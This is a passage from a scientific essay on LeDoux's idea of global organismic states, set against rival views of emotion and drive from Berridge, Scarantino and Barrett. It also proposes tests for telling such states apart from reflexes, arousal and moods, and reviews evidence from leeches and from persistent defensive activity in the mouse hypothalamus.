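Most of the conflict disappears if we separate the start of an episode from its later course. In the calculation above, the circuit's first activity of 1 comes from the tone alone, before any modulators are released, so the wider state cannot have caused it. The modulators account for nearly half of the later activity of 1.875. By then, the circuit is both a cause and an effect of the arousal, so there is little reason to exclude it from the state.

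LeDoux also distinguishes the local state of the survival circuit, which accounts for the first defensive response, from the slower global state. He suspects that most researchers who wrote about a "central state of fear" meant the local one. The global state may still contribute to later defensive behavior, as the situation changes. A rat's first few seconds of freezing are therefore poor evidence about the global state, but its behavior over the next few minutes could be better.

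### Comparison with the central motive state

In 2012, LeDoux described the central motive state as particularly relevant to his proposal. Two years later he explained that he did not want to use the name because, to him, it implies that the state itself organizes and controls behavior, which he did not think anyone had established. He instead called the state of an animal in danger a "defensive organismic state". He also called it a "metaconditioned response", meaning that it depends on the animal's more specific learned responses to the threat.

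LeDoux also wanted to replace the phrase "central state of fear", because it makes readers imagine a frightened rat. Some researchers who had used such language did think of fear as a conscious feeling. Hobart Mowrer, for example, wrote that consciously experienced fear must always be present as a cause of the behavior. LeDoux wrote to several other psychologists who had worked on the subject and asked what they had meant. All four who replied said they had not meant a conscious feeling.

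LeDoux's views are more stable than his changes of terminology suggest. In 2015, he replaced the new name with "defensive motive state", which is close to the wording he had rejected the year before. He still held that defensive responses contribute to the state and that the state does not produce them. In 2022, when he explained what goes into a feeling of fear, he wrote of the consequences of survival circuit activation in the brain and body.

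| | Central motive state | Global organismic state |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A bodily need, together with an incentive in Bindra's version | A trigger that activates a survival circuit |
| Where it is | The brain and spinal cord | The brain and the rest of the body |
| Role in behavior | Determines general activity, specific behavior and readiness to react | Results from specific responses; any further effect is unresolved |
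| Persistence | Part of Bindra's definition | Possible, but not part of the definition |
| Conscious feeling | Not part of the definition | Separate from the state |

The global organismic state and the central motive state are most alike in what they imply about perception. Morgan's readiness to react "in particular ways" is much the same as the sensitivity to relevant stimuli that LeDoux describes. The two ideas differ more on what is needed to produce the state. Bindra thought a need and an incentive produce it together, whereas in LeDoux's account a strong enough food cue can activate the feeding circuit in a rat that is already full.

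The largest difference is that Morgan's state causes behavior, while LeDoux is not sure that his does. If every effect on the animal comes from a component, such as noradrenaline or the central amygdala, a scientist could explain the animal's behavior without mentioning the state. LeDoux replies that the state is at least measurable in principle, so it is more than a name. But a measurable pattern might still have no effects beyond those of its parts.

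### How a state becomes a feeling

LeDoux thinks the global organismic state contributes to some feelings but does not produce them on its own. In his view, a person feels afraid when brain systems that support consciousness represent the state and the person interprets and labels it.

In 2012 LeDoux wrote that this representation would include information about the threat and the surroundings, which survival circuit is active, arousal in the brain and changes in the body, along with memories of similar threats and similar states. The brain combines all this in a "cognitive workspace" that depends largely on prefrontal and parietal cortex, and categorizes the result by comparing it with memory. The feeling may then be only a rough sense of being tense and uncomfortable, or it may resemble earlier experiences of danger. Words make it even more specific, and English has over 30 for varieties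 of fear.

LeDoux compares the forming of a feeling to making soup. Salt, garlic and chicken exist whether or not anybody makes soup, and none of them is soup by itself. Similarly, arousal and bodily changes can occur without any feeling, but they can combine with memories to form a feeling. The pot stands for working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

This view goes back to work LeDoux did in the 1970s with Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients after surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of their brains. The researchers showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. When the researchers asked him about his choice, he said that you need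 a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

LeDoux concluded from this that people interpret their own behavior, including behavior whose causes they can't observe. He thinks they interpret the effects of a survival circuit in a similar way. The shovel experiment didn't involve emotion, so it supports his theory of feelings only by analogy.

More direct evidence comes from people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex. Some of them show bodily responses and amygdala activity when researchers present a visual threat, although they are not aware of seeing anything and have no obvious feeling of fear. Conversely, one study found that a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel fear. LeDoux remarks that this surprised only those who believed that the amygdala produces the feeling.

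The woman's case shows that at least some fear does not require the amygdala, but she may still have been in a global organismic state started by another circuit. LeDoux does believe that some fears, such as the fear of failing to lead a meaningful life, involve no survival circuit.

LeDoux also leaves open whether the state enters working memory as a whole or only some of its components do. If the components are enough to explain feelings, a theory of feelings could do without the global state, just as a theory of behavior might.

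LeDoux's more recent account is more specific about where the brain forms this representation. By 2022, he had adopted a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which a person becomes conscious of something when the brain represents one of its own representations. Consciously seeing an apple, for example, would require the visual cortex to represent the apple and the lateral prefrontal cortex to represent that visual activity. In fear, the second representation would also include arousal and signals from the body. He acknowledges that the network is hypothetical and that areas along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, together with the insula, might be enough.

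### Whether animals feel anything

People often say LeDoux became more skeptical about animal feelings, and between 2012 and 2015 he did shift the burden of proof. In 2012 he left open the possibility that other mammals, other vertebrates or even invertebrates have conscious feelings. He proposed that scientists first find out which mechanisms produce feelings in people and then look for them in other animals. In 2014 he thought it likely that animals can react to threats without feeling anything, and he doubted that science could settle the matter. In 2015 he wrote that Darwin was wrong to believe that humans inherited emotional states of mind, such as the feeling of fear, from other animals.

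LeDoux's conclusions changed less than his tone. He had already written in 2012 that we can never know whether another animal has emotional feelings. In 2022, he was "perfectly comfortable" saying that some animals are likely to have conscious experiences. He expects these to differ from ours, since other primates have less developed versions of the relevant prefrontal areas and most other mammals lack the lateral areas.

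Berridge argued in 2018 that LeDoux had moved from not knowing whether animals have emotions to denying it. The 2014 passages Berridge cites do not quite support this. In one, LeDoux assumes that the defensive state and its components are nonconscious until somebody proves otherwise. But he applies this assumption to people too, because his theory holds that they feel the state only when it reaches awareness. In the other, LeDoux writes that animals can probably react emotionally without feeling emotional. Berridge's quotation omits LeDoux's parenthetical remark that they may feel emotional in some situations.

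Berridge's stronger argument is that LeDoux applies a double standard by requiring proof of feelings in animals but not in people. LeDoux declines to credit a rat with fear because nobody can be certain what a rat feels. But he accepts what other people tell him about their feelings, even though nobody can be certain about those either. Berridge writes that scientists are rarely certain about anything and usually make progress by reducing uncertainty a little at a time.

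LeDoux answers that the two cases differ in what researchers can measure. All healthy human brains have the same basic parts and capacities, so anyone who is conscious has good reason to think that other people are too. People can also report conscious events in words but can respond to nonconscious ones only in other ways, so researchers can compare the two. If a blind patient's heart rate changes in response to a picture and he sincerely reports seeing nothing, researchers have some evidence that the reaction was nonconscious. They can't make this comparison when a rat freezes, because the rat can't give a verbal report.

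This reasonably explains why he studies feelings in humans, but it is a weaker reason to assume that an animal's defensive state is not felt, because the lack of a report does not settle the question. Berridge also doubts that reports are as reliable as LeDoux suggests, because people sometimes invent explanations for their choices, and paying attention to a pleasure can reduce it. He adds that computer programs may soon talk so convincingly about enjoying sunsets that listeners will think the programs have feelings. LeDoux concedes that reports do not always match experience, since he thinks the two depend partly on different circuits, but he still considers reports the best evidence available.

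### Emotion without feeling

Berridge's other objection is that emotions can occur in people who don't feel them. In an experiment he describes, participants saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. The researchers then offered them a fruit drink. Thirsty participants poured more, drank more and were willing to pay much more for it after happy faces than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

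Berridge infers that people reacted positively to one kind of face and negatively to the other, because alertness alone should have changed drinking in the same direction for both. The reactions affected only people who were already thirsty, which fits Bindra's view that need and stimulus work together. They also influenced behavior some minutes after the faces had gone.

LeDoux can accept all of this. He has long cited experiments with stimuli that people don't notice as evidence that threat processing is separate from feeling. He and Berridge disagree about whether a reaction that isn't felt counts as an emotion. Berridge doesn't object to using "emotion" only for feelings, but he objects to presenting that choice as a discovery about what emotions are, because that would need evidence.

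The experiment supports the claim that a reaction can be good or bad for a person and change behavior without a reported feeling, but it does not show that a global organismic state, which involves the whole brain and body, can do so. The researchers measured drinking, spending and mood, and a small bias in how attractive the drink seemed could change those. Berridge himself notes that glimpsing a face is not the same as having a full emotion.

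### Scarantino: the state is the emotion

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, agrees with LeDoux about much of the biology. Both think that a threat activates a circuit below the cortex, that this leads to a global state that need not involve any feeling, and that the cortex then helps the animal fit its behavior to the circumstances. But Scarantino would call the state fear, or more exactly "basic fear", and use "the feeling of fear" for the conscious experience.

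Scarantino belongs to a tradition that tries to explain emotions by how they motivate action. Older theories in this tradition held that each basic emotion produces a fixed set of facial expressions, bodily changes and actions. Researchers looked for these sets for decades without finding them. Scarantino concludes that the everyday category of fear is too mixed to have a single pattern, and that scientists should define a narrower kind, much as memory researchers separated short-term from long-term memory. He thinks learning can change both what triggers basic fear and how the animal responds, so he does not expect every frightened animal to behave alike.

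LeDoux once used "emotion" for nonconscious states. He dropped this usage, along with the phrase "fear circuit", because readers thought he meant the feeling. Since most people understand emotions as feelings, he thinks scientists should too.

Scarantino has three replies. First, people do not consistently use emotion words for feelings. Somebody who says that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid is using fear to explain what Tom did. Second, ordinary usage should not determine scientific terms. Many people were presumably confused when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet, but that was no reason to change the definition back. Third, LeDoux's proposal could cause new confusion, because many emotion researchers already distinguish emotions from feelings. If they read that fear depends on the cortex, they may think LeDoux means that the system for dealing with danger is in the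 cortex, which is the opposite of his view.

LeDoux has an answer to the example of Pluto in a passage he wrote in 2015 and quoted again in 2022. He argues that astronomers can ignore everyday beliefs about the stars because those beliefs don't affect the stars. Beliefs about the mind do affect how people think and act, so psychologists have to take them seriously. This is a good reason to study what people mean by fear, but psychologists could do that and still use the word in a narrower technical sense if they defined it clearly.

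LeDoux's objection to a single category of fear is harder to dismiss. People can be afraid of a bear, of freezing to death on a mountain or of losing a job, and he thinks only the person's interpretation of the situation connects these cases. Scarantino avoids this problem by limiting his account to "basic fear", which leaves out much of what people call fear.

The disagreement is also about causation. Scarantino treats basic fear as a hidden cause that stands between a threat and the animal's responses to it, and he notes that LeDoux is more tentative about giving the state any causal power. If Scarantino is right, changing the state should change several responses together, whereas if the state is just the sum of the responses, changing it means changing them one by one.

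### Barrett: emotions made as needed

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the hidden cause altogether. In her view, the brain has no dedicated circuit that produces fear whenever an animal needs it. According to Scarantino, she holds that an emotion arises when a person categorizes core affect, a more basic bodily condition that is roughly how pleasant or unpleasant and how aroused the person feels. A pounding heart might become part of fear in a dark street and part of excitement at a concert. Barrett also denies that a growling dog feels anger, because she thinks it lacks the human concept needed to construct the emotion.

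In 2006 and 2007, Barrett gave three arguments against inherited emotion circuits. Much of the evidence from animals came from electrical stimulation of the brain, which is imprecise. The emotions that researchers claimed to find in animals did not match human categories. And brain scans of people showed similar areas active in different emotions.

LeDoux agreed in 2012 that the evidence for circuits dedicated to the traditional basic emotions was weak, which is partly why he proposed survival circuits instead. But he rejected the use of brain scans as evidence against dedicated circuits. An area may look equally active in two emotions because the same cells are active in both or because two different groups of cells lie close together, and scans cannot distinguish between these cases. He cited a study of one small region of the hypothalamus in which separate groups of neurons contributed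 to mating and to attacking an intruder. In monkeys, different neurons in the amygdala responded to attractive and aversive signals.

By 2022, LeDoux had placed his model between Barrett's kind of theory and the older theories of basic emotions. He agrees with Barrett that the brain assembles the conscious experience of fear in the moment from memory, interpretation and signals from the body. But constructionists, as psychologists call those who share Barrett's general approach, usually treat arousal and pleasantness as general activities of the brain, while LeDoux thinks whichever survival circuit is active triggers them.

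Barrett's emphasis on variation also raises a difficulty for LeDoux's account of survival circuits, even if feelings are set aside. Animals can escape a predator by running, flying or swimming, and LeDoux defines a defense circuit by its function so that it can include all of these. He also thinks a single animal probably has several defense circuits. But if both the movement and the circuit can differ from one threat to the next, two episodes might share only the goal of staying safe. To show that they also share a state, researchers would need to find a pattern of brain activity that recurs across different threats and movements. The hypothalamus study answers Barrett's point about brain scans by finding separate cells for mating and attack, but it does not establish that either group of cells organizes the rest of the brain.

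## What separates a global state from arousal, a reflex or a mood

When a shadow passes over a fruit fly, the fly may try to escape. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, use this case to distinguish a reflex from an internal state. A reflex is enough to explain the response if the shadow only triggers an escape movement. But if the shadow also changes how the fly later responds to other things, the fly must have carried something over from one situation to the next. Researchers have since measured how such shadows affect flies. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) concludes that the fly has at least a building block of emotion.

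A global organismic state has to do more than this. The definitions of Morgan, Bindra and LeDoux, together with work on simpler animals, suggest six tests:

- **Persistence:** the state continues after its trigger has gone.
- **Breadth:** it changes functions that can otherwise operate separately, such as heart rate, memory and feeding.
- **Selectivity:** the changes serve one need more than others.
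- **Priority:** that need gains precedence over rival needs.
- **Changed response:** the animal reacts differently to the same stimulus.
- **Termination:** the state ends when the animal has met the need.

### Telling a state from a reflex

In the knee-jerk reflex, a tap below the kneecap moves the leg and does little else. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, contrasts this with fear, which a tiger, a bear or a person with a gun can all cause, and which can make someone hide, run or fight. He calls this "fan-in/fan-out" because many inputs can lead to one central state, which can then produce many outputs.

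The breadth test concerns a state's outputs. By LeDoux's definition, a state that changed only one thing would not be global. Anderson and Adolphs also expect a fear-like state to affect hormones, heart rate, attention and memory as well as movement. But effects must be separable to be counted separately. A rat's heart beats fast when it runs, whatever state the rat is in, so counting the running and the heartbeat as two effects would exaggerate the breadth.

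Persistence is easier to measure. Anderson and Adolphs describe how repeated puffs of air leave fruit flies more active for some time afterwards, with dopamine controlling how long this lasts. In another experiment, researchers briefly activated a group of neurons in male flies with light, and the flies continued their courtship song for minutes.

Bindra made persistence part of his definition, but LeDoux did not. It seems best to treat persistence as typical of global states rather than necessary. If a tone reorganized a rat's whole brain while it sounded and had no effect a second later, the rat would still have been in a global state, though an unusual one. Persistence is not sufficient either. According to Adolphs, a young zebrafish hunts with coordinated, persistent movements, yet the circuit that triggers them mostly just detects certain kinds of visual motion.

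One test of a global state is whether it changes the effect of the same stimulus. When a fly is hungry, certain neurons become more active and release dopamine onto the nerve cells that detect sugar, which then respond more strongly to the same sugar. Rats that lost sodium also reacted differently to the salt lever. The test closely matches Morgan's idea of readiness. A global state must pass it, because if an animal's reactions depended only on the stimulus, there would be no reason to mention a state. But many lesser changes also pass, such as a tired muscle responding less to the same nerve signal.

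*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes a more demanding test. An animal that has learned to press a lever for a particular food is allowed to eat that food elsewhere until it is full, then returned to the lever. If it has had little training, it no longer presses, but after a great deal of training it presses anyway because the movement has become a habit. On this account, the early pressing depends on a state between stimulus and action, while the habit does not.

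The same paper argues that classical conditioning requires no such state, since it can link a stimulus directly to a response, such as Pavlov's bell to salivation or a tone to freezing. This is another reason, besides the early onset of freezing, not to treat freezing alone as evidence of a global state.

### Telling a state from arousal

Arousal, like a global state, can be broad and persistent, and it can change an animal's reactions. The main difference is that a global state is selective. To test for this, an experimenter has to give the animal opportunities that serve different needs. A hungry rat that works harder for food but no harder for water shows a selective change, whereas one that works harder for everything may just be aroused.

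Hebb's general drive would fail this test. LeDoux's state would pass, because signals for food, water and shock have different effects. But general arousal is one of its ingredients, so the test has to apply to the whole pattern, not to each part. A global organismic state needs at least this much selectivity to differ from generalized arousal. How selective arousal itself can be is unsettled. Anderson and Adolphs cite evidence that flies have at least two forms of arousal, which dopamine regulates in opposite directions.

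A global state should also raise the priority of one need. LeDoux writes that an active survival circuit makes some responses more likely and inhibits other activities. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) suggests that when a predator catches an animal, the prey's nervous system may suppress pain that would otherwise disable it. This makes it easier for the animal to fight or flee first and tend the injury later.

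Priority has limits, however. Mobbs and colleagues quote a formula by Steven Lima and Lawrence Dill for the risk that a predator kills an animal:

P(killed) = 1 − exp(−α × d × T)

Here α is the rate of encounters with predators, d is the probability that an encounter is fatal, and T is the time the animal is exposed. If there are 0.2 encounters an hour and one in ten is fatal, an hour of feeding in the open carries a risk of death of about 2 percent, and five hours a risk of nearly 10 percent. A starving animal might stay out for five hours, though a well-fed one has no reason to.

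The test should therefore require only that a global state raise the priority of its need, not that this need always take precedence. Priority also doesn't separate a global state from a reflex, since reflexes take over quickly too. Adolphs thinks emotions inherited their priority from reflexes.

### Telling a state from a mood

A low mood can last for weeks and affect sleep, appetite and memory. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that some types of depression can arise without any external stimulus. Adolphs distinguishes moods from emotions partly by their time course, because emotions come in episodes. But duration alone doesn't reliably distinguish a mood from other states, since an animal can stay hungry for weeks during a famine without being in a mood.

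The more useful difference is how the state ends. LeDoux's survival episodes end when the need is met, but nothing comparable ends a mood that isn't about anything. An experimenter can check this by separating the need from the trigger. If a food cue stays on while a rat eats until it is full, the rat's food-seeking state should still end.

Termination is the most disputed of the six tests. Hormones can prolong the state after an animal has reached safety, and some needs can't be met for a long time, if ever. Global states therefore typically end on time, but one that doesn't is still a global state.

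### Anderson and Adolphs's four marks

Anderson and Adolphs propose a shorter list for recognizing emotion states in very different animals, consisting of scalability, valence, persistence and generalization.

Scalability means that the state can be weak or strong, and that a stronger state may produce a different kind of behavior. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant and squirts ink when it is close. Similarly, Mobbs and colleagues write that a rat some distance from a cat freezes, or flees if it can, while a rat very close to one panics and runs or fights.

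Valence is whether the state is positive or negative. Anderson and Adolphs connect it to Darwin's observation that opposite emotions tend to produce opposite movements. For instance, a male fly holds one wing out horizontally when he courts a female and raises both when he threatens another male.

Generalization means that different triggers can cause the same state, one state can have many effects, and a state that begins in one situation can influence behavior in another. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees reacted more pessimistically to ambiguous odors that had nothing to do with the shaking.

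Only persistence appears under the same name in both lists. Generalization includes breadth and much of what the changed-response test measures. Selectivity, priority and termination have no equivalent among the four marks. Valence is related to selectivity but weaker, since it distinguishes approach from avoidance but not hunger from thirst. It also doesn't distinguish emotions from moods, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports broad agreement that both have it.

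The lists differ because they have different purposes. Anderson and Adolphs wanted features that all emotions share, to look for in flies and worms, and they suggest looking for behavior with "some or all" of these properties. They did not set out to define a state that organizes an animal around one need.

The marks may also vary independently. *Examining affective structure in chickens* raises the possibility that some punishments have mild but lasting effects and others have strong but brief ones. Measuring only the strength of a reaction may therefore reveal little about how long it lasts.

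Any list of criteria for a global state is partly a choice. *Animal emotion* points out that different definitions of emotion give different answers about which animals have emotions, and Adolphs thinks the exact boundary between reflexes and emotions may be more a convention than a discovery.

### Interrupts, modes and coordinating programs

Three older theories explain why a system might need whole-system control at all, and each accounts for some of the tests better than others.

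In 1967, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, considered a system that has many goals but can work on only one or a few at a time. Such a system needs a way to stop working on a goal once the result is good enough, and an interrupt that sets aside the current activity when something urgent happens. Simon linked emotion mainly to the interrupt, and Adolphs cites him for the idea that emotions take priority over other behavior.

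The interrupt explains priority well but doesn't explain persistence. A cook might hear a smoke alarm, find that it is false and go back to chopping onions. An interrupt could produce all of this without leaving any trace. If she then reacts sharply to every faint smell of burning, something has outlasted the interruption.

The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 1987 that the mind consists of many separate processors that communicate through two kinds of signal. One kind carries information, for example that there is smoke in the kitchen. The other puts the processors into a common mode without carrying any such information. They proposed five basic modes, corresponding to happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger and disgust, which arise when a person's plans become more or less likely to succeed.

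A common mode explains why a state is broad, since one signal reaches many processors, and why it lasts, since the processors can stay in the mode. The signal doesn't specify its cause, so a person can be anxious or sad without knowing why. Oatley and Johnson-Laird could therefore explain emotions and objectless moods by the same mechanism, whereas the selectivity and termination tests put them in different categories.

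John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, began with the observation that specialized programs can conflict. Falling asleep and escaping from a lion require different heart rates, muscle activity and uses of attention, so an animal that tried to do both at once would probably fail at both. They proposed that emotions are higher-level programs that evolved to switch other programs on and off in combinations suited to recurring problems.

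One of their examples is a person walking alone at night who suspects that someone is following. The person's hearing seems sharper, hunger fades, and the person starts to see the surroundings as hiding places and escape routes. Of the three theories, this one is closest to LeDoux's description, and it explains selectivity best because each program deals with a particular problem. But it gives the coordinating program a causal role, which LeDoux leaves unresolved. Coordination would plausibly be useful, but that is not evidence that a single program provides it.

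### Eight hard cases

The table applies the six tests to cases that resemble a global state in some respects. The judgments about everyday cases are approximate.

| Case | Tests it meets | Tests it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Priority, some breadth | Persistence, selectivity, termination | A bang interrupts almost anything, but the jolt is brief and its end doesn't depend on meeting a need |
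| Caffeine | Breadth, changed response | Selectivity, priority, termination | It raises alertness for many tasks; its effects last, but so does the drug in the blood |
| Sleep | Arguably all six | None clearly | It affects brain and body, displaces other activities and usually ends after enough sleep |
| Seizure affecting the whole brain | Breadth, priority, changed response, sometimes persistence | Selectivity, termination | It disrupts many functions, but the disruption serves no need |
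| Low mood without an object | Persistence, breadth, changed response | Selectivity, termination | Good news may bring little pleasure, but no particular need accounts for the mood |
| Thirst | All except perhaps persistence | None clearly | Drinking ends it, but the shortage of water that causes it usually lasts until then |
| Thermostat | Selectivity, termination, sometimes persistence and changed response | Breadth, priority | It controls one quantity and has no rival needs |
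| Computer's low-battery mode | Arguably all six | None clearly | It dims the screen and delays other work to save energy until the battery has recharged |

Even a simple switch such as a thermostat can pass four of the tests. Suppose it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room was recently cold and off if it was recently warm, so the same temperature has two different effects. The heating also continues after the temperature has risen above the point that triggered it. Passing several tests therefore means little without breadth.

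Thirst is a global state in LeDoux's scheme, because fluid balance is one of the survival functions he lists. Adolphs doesn't count thirst as an emotion, because it is not about anything in the environment. Both can be right, because global organismic states are not meant to be the same category as emotions.

Sleep is harder to classify because it meets the tests largely by shutting things down, while LeDoux's global organismic state makes an animal especially sensitive to anything relevant to its need. Sleepiness may be a better candidate, since a sleepy animal might look for a nest and be less interested in food.

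The low-battery mode is the hardest case to classify because it has breadth, and some devices stay in it until the battery is well above the level that triggered it. Anderson and Adolphs's four marks would exclude it more easily, because it is usually either on or off and only a low charge or a user's command starts it. But they would admit the low mood, which can be mild or severe, is negative, lasts and affects many situations, so neither list is simply stricter than the other.

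LeDoux's description also includes memory and learning, which is another reason not to count low-battery mode as a global state. A laptop in that mode doesn't look for a charger or remember where it last found one. Someone could build a machine that did, so this doesn't show that a machine couldn't have a global state.

### Injured leeches

Most animals are more complex than a thermostat and harder to take apart, so researchers usually have to decide whether one state connects several changes they observe in behavior. Dockendorf and Burrell (2025) faced this problem with medicinal leeches in *Injury alters sensory, motor, and integrative elements underlying operant conditioning*.

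Leeches generally avoid light. The researchers put each one in a lit chamber connected to a dark chamber by a passage containing 40 grams of gravel. Each leech had five trials of up to three minutes. Uninjured leeches crossed faster with practice and were still faster two hours later. The researchers then pierced the rear sucker of 14 leeches with a pin, waited half an hour and trained them in the same way. They repeated the training 6 and 12 days later.

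On the day of the injury, the leeches left the lit chamber unusually quickly on the first trial, but they did not improve over the next four and showed no memory of the task two hours later. By day 6 they could learn the task again but still forgot it within two hours. By day 12 they could learn it and still remember it two hours later.

The injured leeches also withdrew from lighter touches and spent less time exploring the lit chamber and more time in the gravel, exploring it. They swam for a few seconds per trial, in water so shallow that they had to tilt onto their sides, while uninjured leeches hardly swam at all. But they spent less time crawling, so a general increase in activity doesn't explain their quick escapes.

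In a separate test in dimmer light, leeches took an average of 155 seconds before injury to leave a chamber lit only from above. After injury they left much sooner, although the light was the same. Dockendorf and Burrell infer instead that the injury made light more aversive. They suggest that an injured leech is more vulnerable to predators and does better to hide, and that focusing on escape leaves it less attention for learning about the gravel.

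The researchers acknowledge that the injury might merely have sensitized several reflexes, which would be a simpler explanation. Drawing on LeDoux's idea of survival circuits, they argue in response that none of the changes would be enough on its own, but that together the changes in motivation, exploration, learning and movement form a coordinated response to injury.

The light test is good evidence that the leeches' response changed, and the number of affected behaviors is evidence that the change was broad. But some of these behaviors may be connected in a simpler way. A leech that escapes quickly on its first trial has less room to improve, so its dislike of light could directly explain part of its apparent failure to learn. It would not explain why the leeches were slower two hours later.

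Persistence is harder to judge because a healing wound may keep sending signals for days, so the trigger may still have been present. The researchers did not offer the leeches food or a mate, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety took priority over other needs. Selectivity depends on their interpretation that all the changes help a leech avoid predators.

The changes also disappeared at different times. Avoidance of light was back to normal by day 6, but sensitivity to touch was still raised on day 12. According to the paper's abstract, movement and exploration had recovered by then, but in its results the leeches still crawled less and explored differently. This pattern could come from one state whose effects fade at different rates, or from several separate changes with a common cause. It would help to know whether the leeches that avoided light most strongly also learned worst.

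### Avoiding a circular explanation

Critics found explanations based on drives circular, and explanations based on global states risk the same flaw. An observer who infers a protective state from a leech's quick escapes can't then use that state to explain them.

Another difficulty with LeDoux's account is that it counts the responses as parts of the state, and a state that partly consists of freezing can't cause that freezing. Anderson and Adolphs avoid this by locating the state in the central nervous system and treating the responses as its effects. To decide what belongs to the state, Adolphs proposes changing a structure and seeing whether the state must change with it. Someone who is completely paralyzed can still be afraid, so the motor neurons are not part of the fear. He admits that the method becomes difficult deeper in the brain, where the relevant areas are densely connected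 in both directions.

Predicting one response from another, as with hunger, is one way to avoid circular reasoning. Berridge argues that psychologists can study emotional processes in animals by finding the rules that govern those processes, without knowing what the animals feel. The salt experiment tested one such rule.

Another approach is to measure something besides behavior. *Cognitive appraisal of environmental stimuli induces emotion-like states in fish* reports that stimuli of different value and importance to the fish produced different patterns of behavior, which were associated with particular physiological and molecular states. This is better evidence than behavior alone, but a hormone level could be just another response to the stimulus, so its correlation with behavior doesn't show that a central state caused both.

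The strongest evidence comes from changing the supposed state directly. If researchers activate certain neurons when no threat is present and the animal's heart rate, attention and feeding all change, they have tested the cause rather than inferred it from its effects. The evidence is stronger still if blocking the same neurons during a real threat prevents those changes. The experiment that prolonged courtship song in flies also activated neurons, but it showed an effect on only one kind of behavior.

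Even then, the neurons might just trigger several separate reflexes. To rule this out, researchers must show that the neurons change how the animal responds to whatever it meets next. Adolphs describes a small group of neurons that control aggression in flies and seem to do this. They work through other neurons to change how likely an outside stimulus is to provoke an attack, but do not cause an attack by themselves.

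## How such states persist and spread in animal brains

Recording methods have improved since LeDoux pointed out their limits in 2012. In calcium imaging, researchers give selected neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active, and watch them through a tiny lens in the brain. Thin probes with hundreds of recording sites can record from neurons in several regions at once. Researchers can also use optogenetics to control neurons, adding light-sensitive proteins to them and switching them on or off with light.

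So far, these methods have revealed more about how states persist than about how they spread. Much of the evidence on persistence comes from one small part of the hypothalamus and from one laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), led by David Anderson, who proposed the four marks of emotion states with Adolphs.

### How a brief input can have a long effect

Activity in a typical neuron fades within tens of milliseconds of a brief input, but a mouse can stay wary for minutes after a predator has left. The usual explanation is recurrent excitation, in which neurons excite one another and so keep the group active. The simplest model describes the activity of the whole group by a single number, x:

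τ dx/dt = −x + wx + input

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the activity changes, and w is the strength with which the group excites itself. The time constant τ is how long the activity would take to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value if w were 0. Once the input has stopped, the two remaining terms add up to −(1 − w)x. The activity therefore fades with a longer, effective time constant:

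τ / (1 − w)

If τ is 20 milliseconds and w is 0.99, the effective time constant is 2 seconds. With the same τ, a time constant of 100 seconds requires a w of 0.9998.

Unlike the activity in LeDoux's loop as modeled earlier, this activity continues after the stimulus ends, because the group's own activity is one of its inputs.

The value of w must be extremely precise. If it is slightly too small, the activity fades much too soon, and if it is above 1, the activity grows without limit. With a slower signal, w can be much less precise. The table compares two groups that both need an effective time constant of 100 seconds.

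| | Fast signals (τ = 20 milliseconds) | Slow signals (τ = 20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Required w | 0.9998 | 0.8 |
| Result if w is 0.1 percent too small | 17 seconds | 99.6 seconds |
| Result if w is 0.1 percent too large | Activity grows without limit | 100.4 seconds |
| Result if w is 10 percent too small | 0.2 seconds | 71 seconds |

Connections between neurons change with experience, so it is hard to see how a brain could keep w accurate to a few parts in ten thousand. Slow chemical signals are therefore an attractive explanation for how these states persist. Neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids that neurons release) and many other neuromodulators start a series of reactions inside the receiving cell that can alter its responses for many seconds.

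### After the rat has gone

Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-specific hypothalamic encoding of a persistent defensive state*, recorded from neurons in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, which mice need for normal defenses against predators. When the researchers held an anesthetized rat close to a mouse for ten seconds, the neurons quickly became active and stayed active for over a minute after the rat was gone. Their activity faded with a time constant of about 27 seconds. A toy rat had a weaker and briefer effect.

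The change in the mice's behavior also outlasted the rat's presence. In another experiment, a mouse spent ten minutes in an open arena before a caged, awake rat appeared above it for 15 seconds. For several minutes afterwards, the mouse stayed closer to the walls, which is a common sign of anxiety in rodents. Mice that entered the arena only after the rat had left did not do this, so a lingering smell is unlikely to be the cause.

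The researchers then used light to silence the neurons for three minutes. When the silencing began just before the rat appeared, the mice did not move toward the walls. When it began just after the rat had gone, the mice moved toward the walls at first but returned to normal sooner than untreated mice. The second result matters more for persistence because the neurons had already responded to the rat. If they only triggered the defense, silencing them then should have made no difference.

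When Kennedy and colleagues used a toxin to stop these neurons from releasing transmitters, the neurons responded just as strongly to the rat, but the response faded faster. Its persistence must therefore depend partly on signals that the neurons send, either to one another or through other neurons that signal back. In slices of brain tissue, the researchers found that the neurons do excite one another. Their computer models of the group reproduced the recordings only when they combined this mutual excitation with slow chemical signals and included fast inhibition to keep the network stable.

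Some of the neurons were most active when the rat appeared and others only after it had gone. The team also tested other stimuli, including another mouse and ultrasonic sounds that resemble a rat's distress calls. Of the neurons that responded to at least one of five stimuli, 44 percent responded to only one. Tens of seconds after the mouse met a stimulus, a computer program could still identify which one it was from the neurons' activity.

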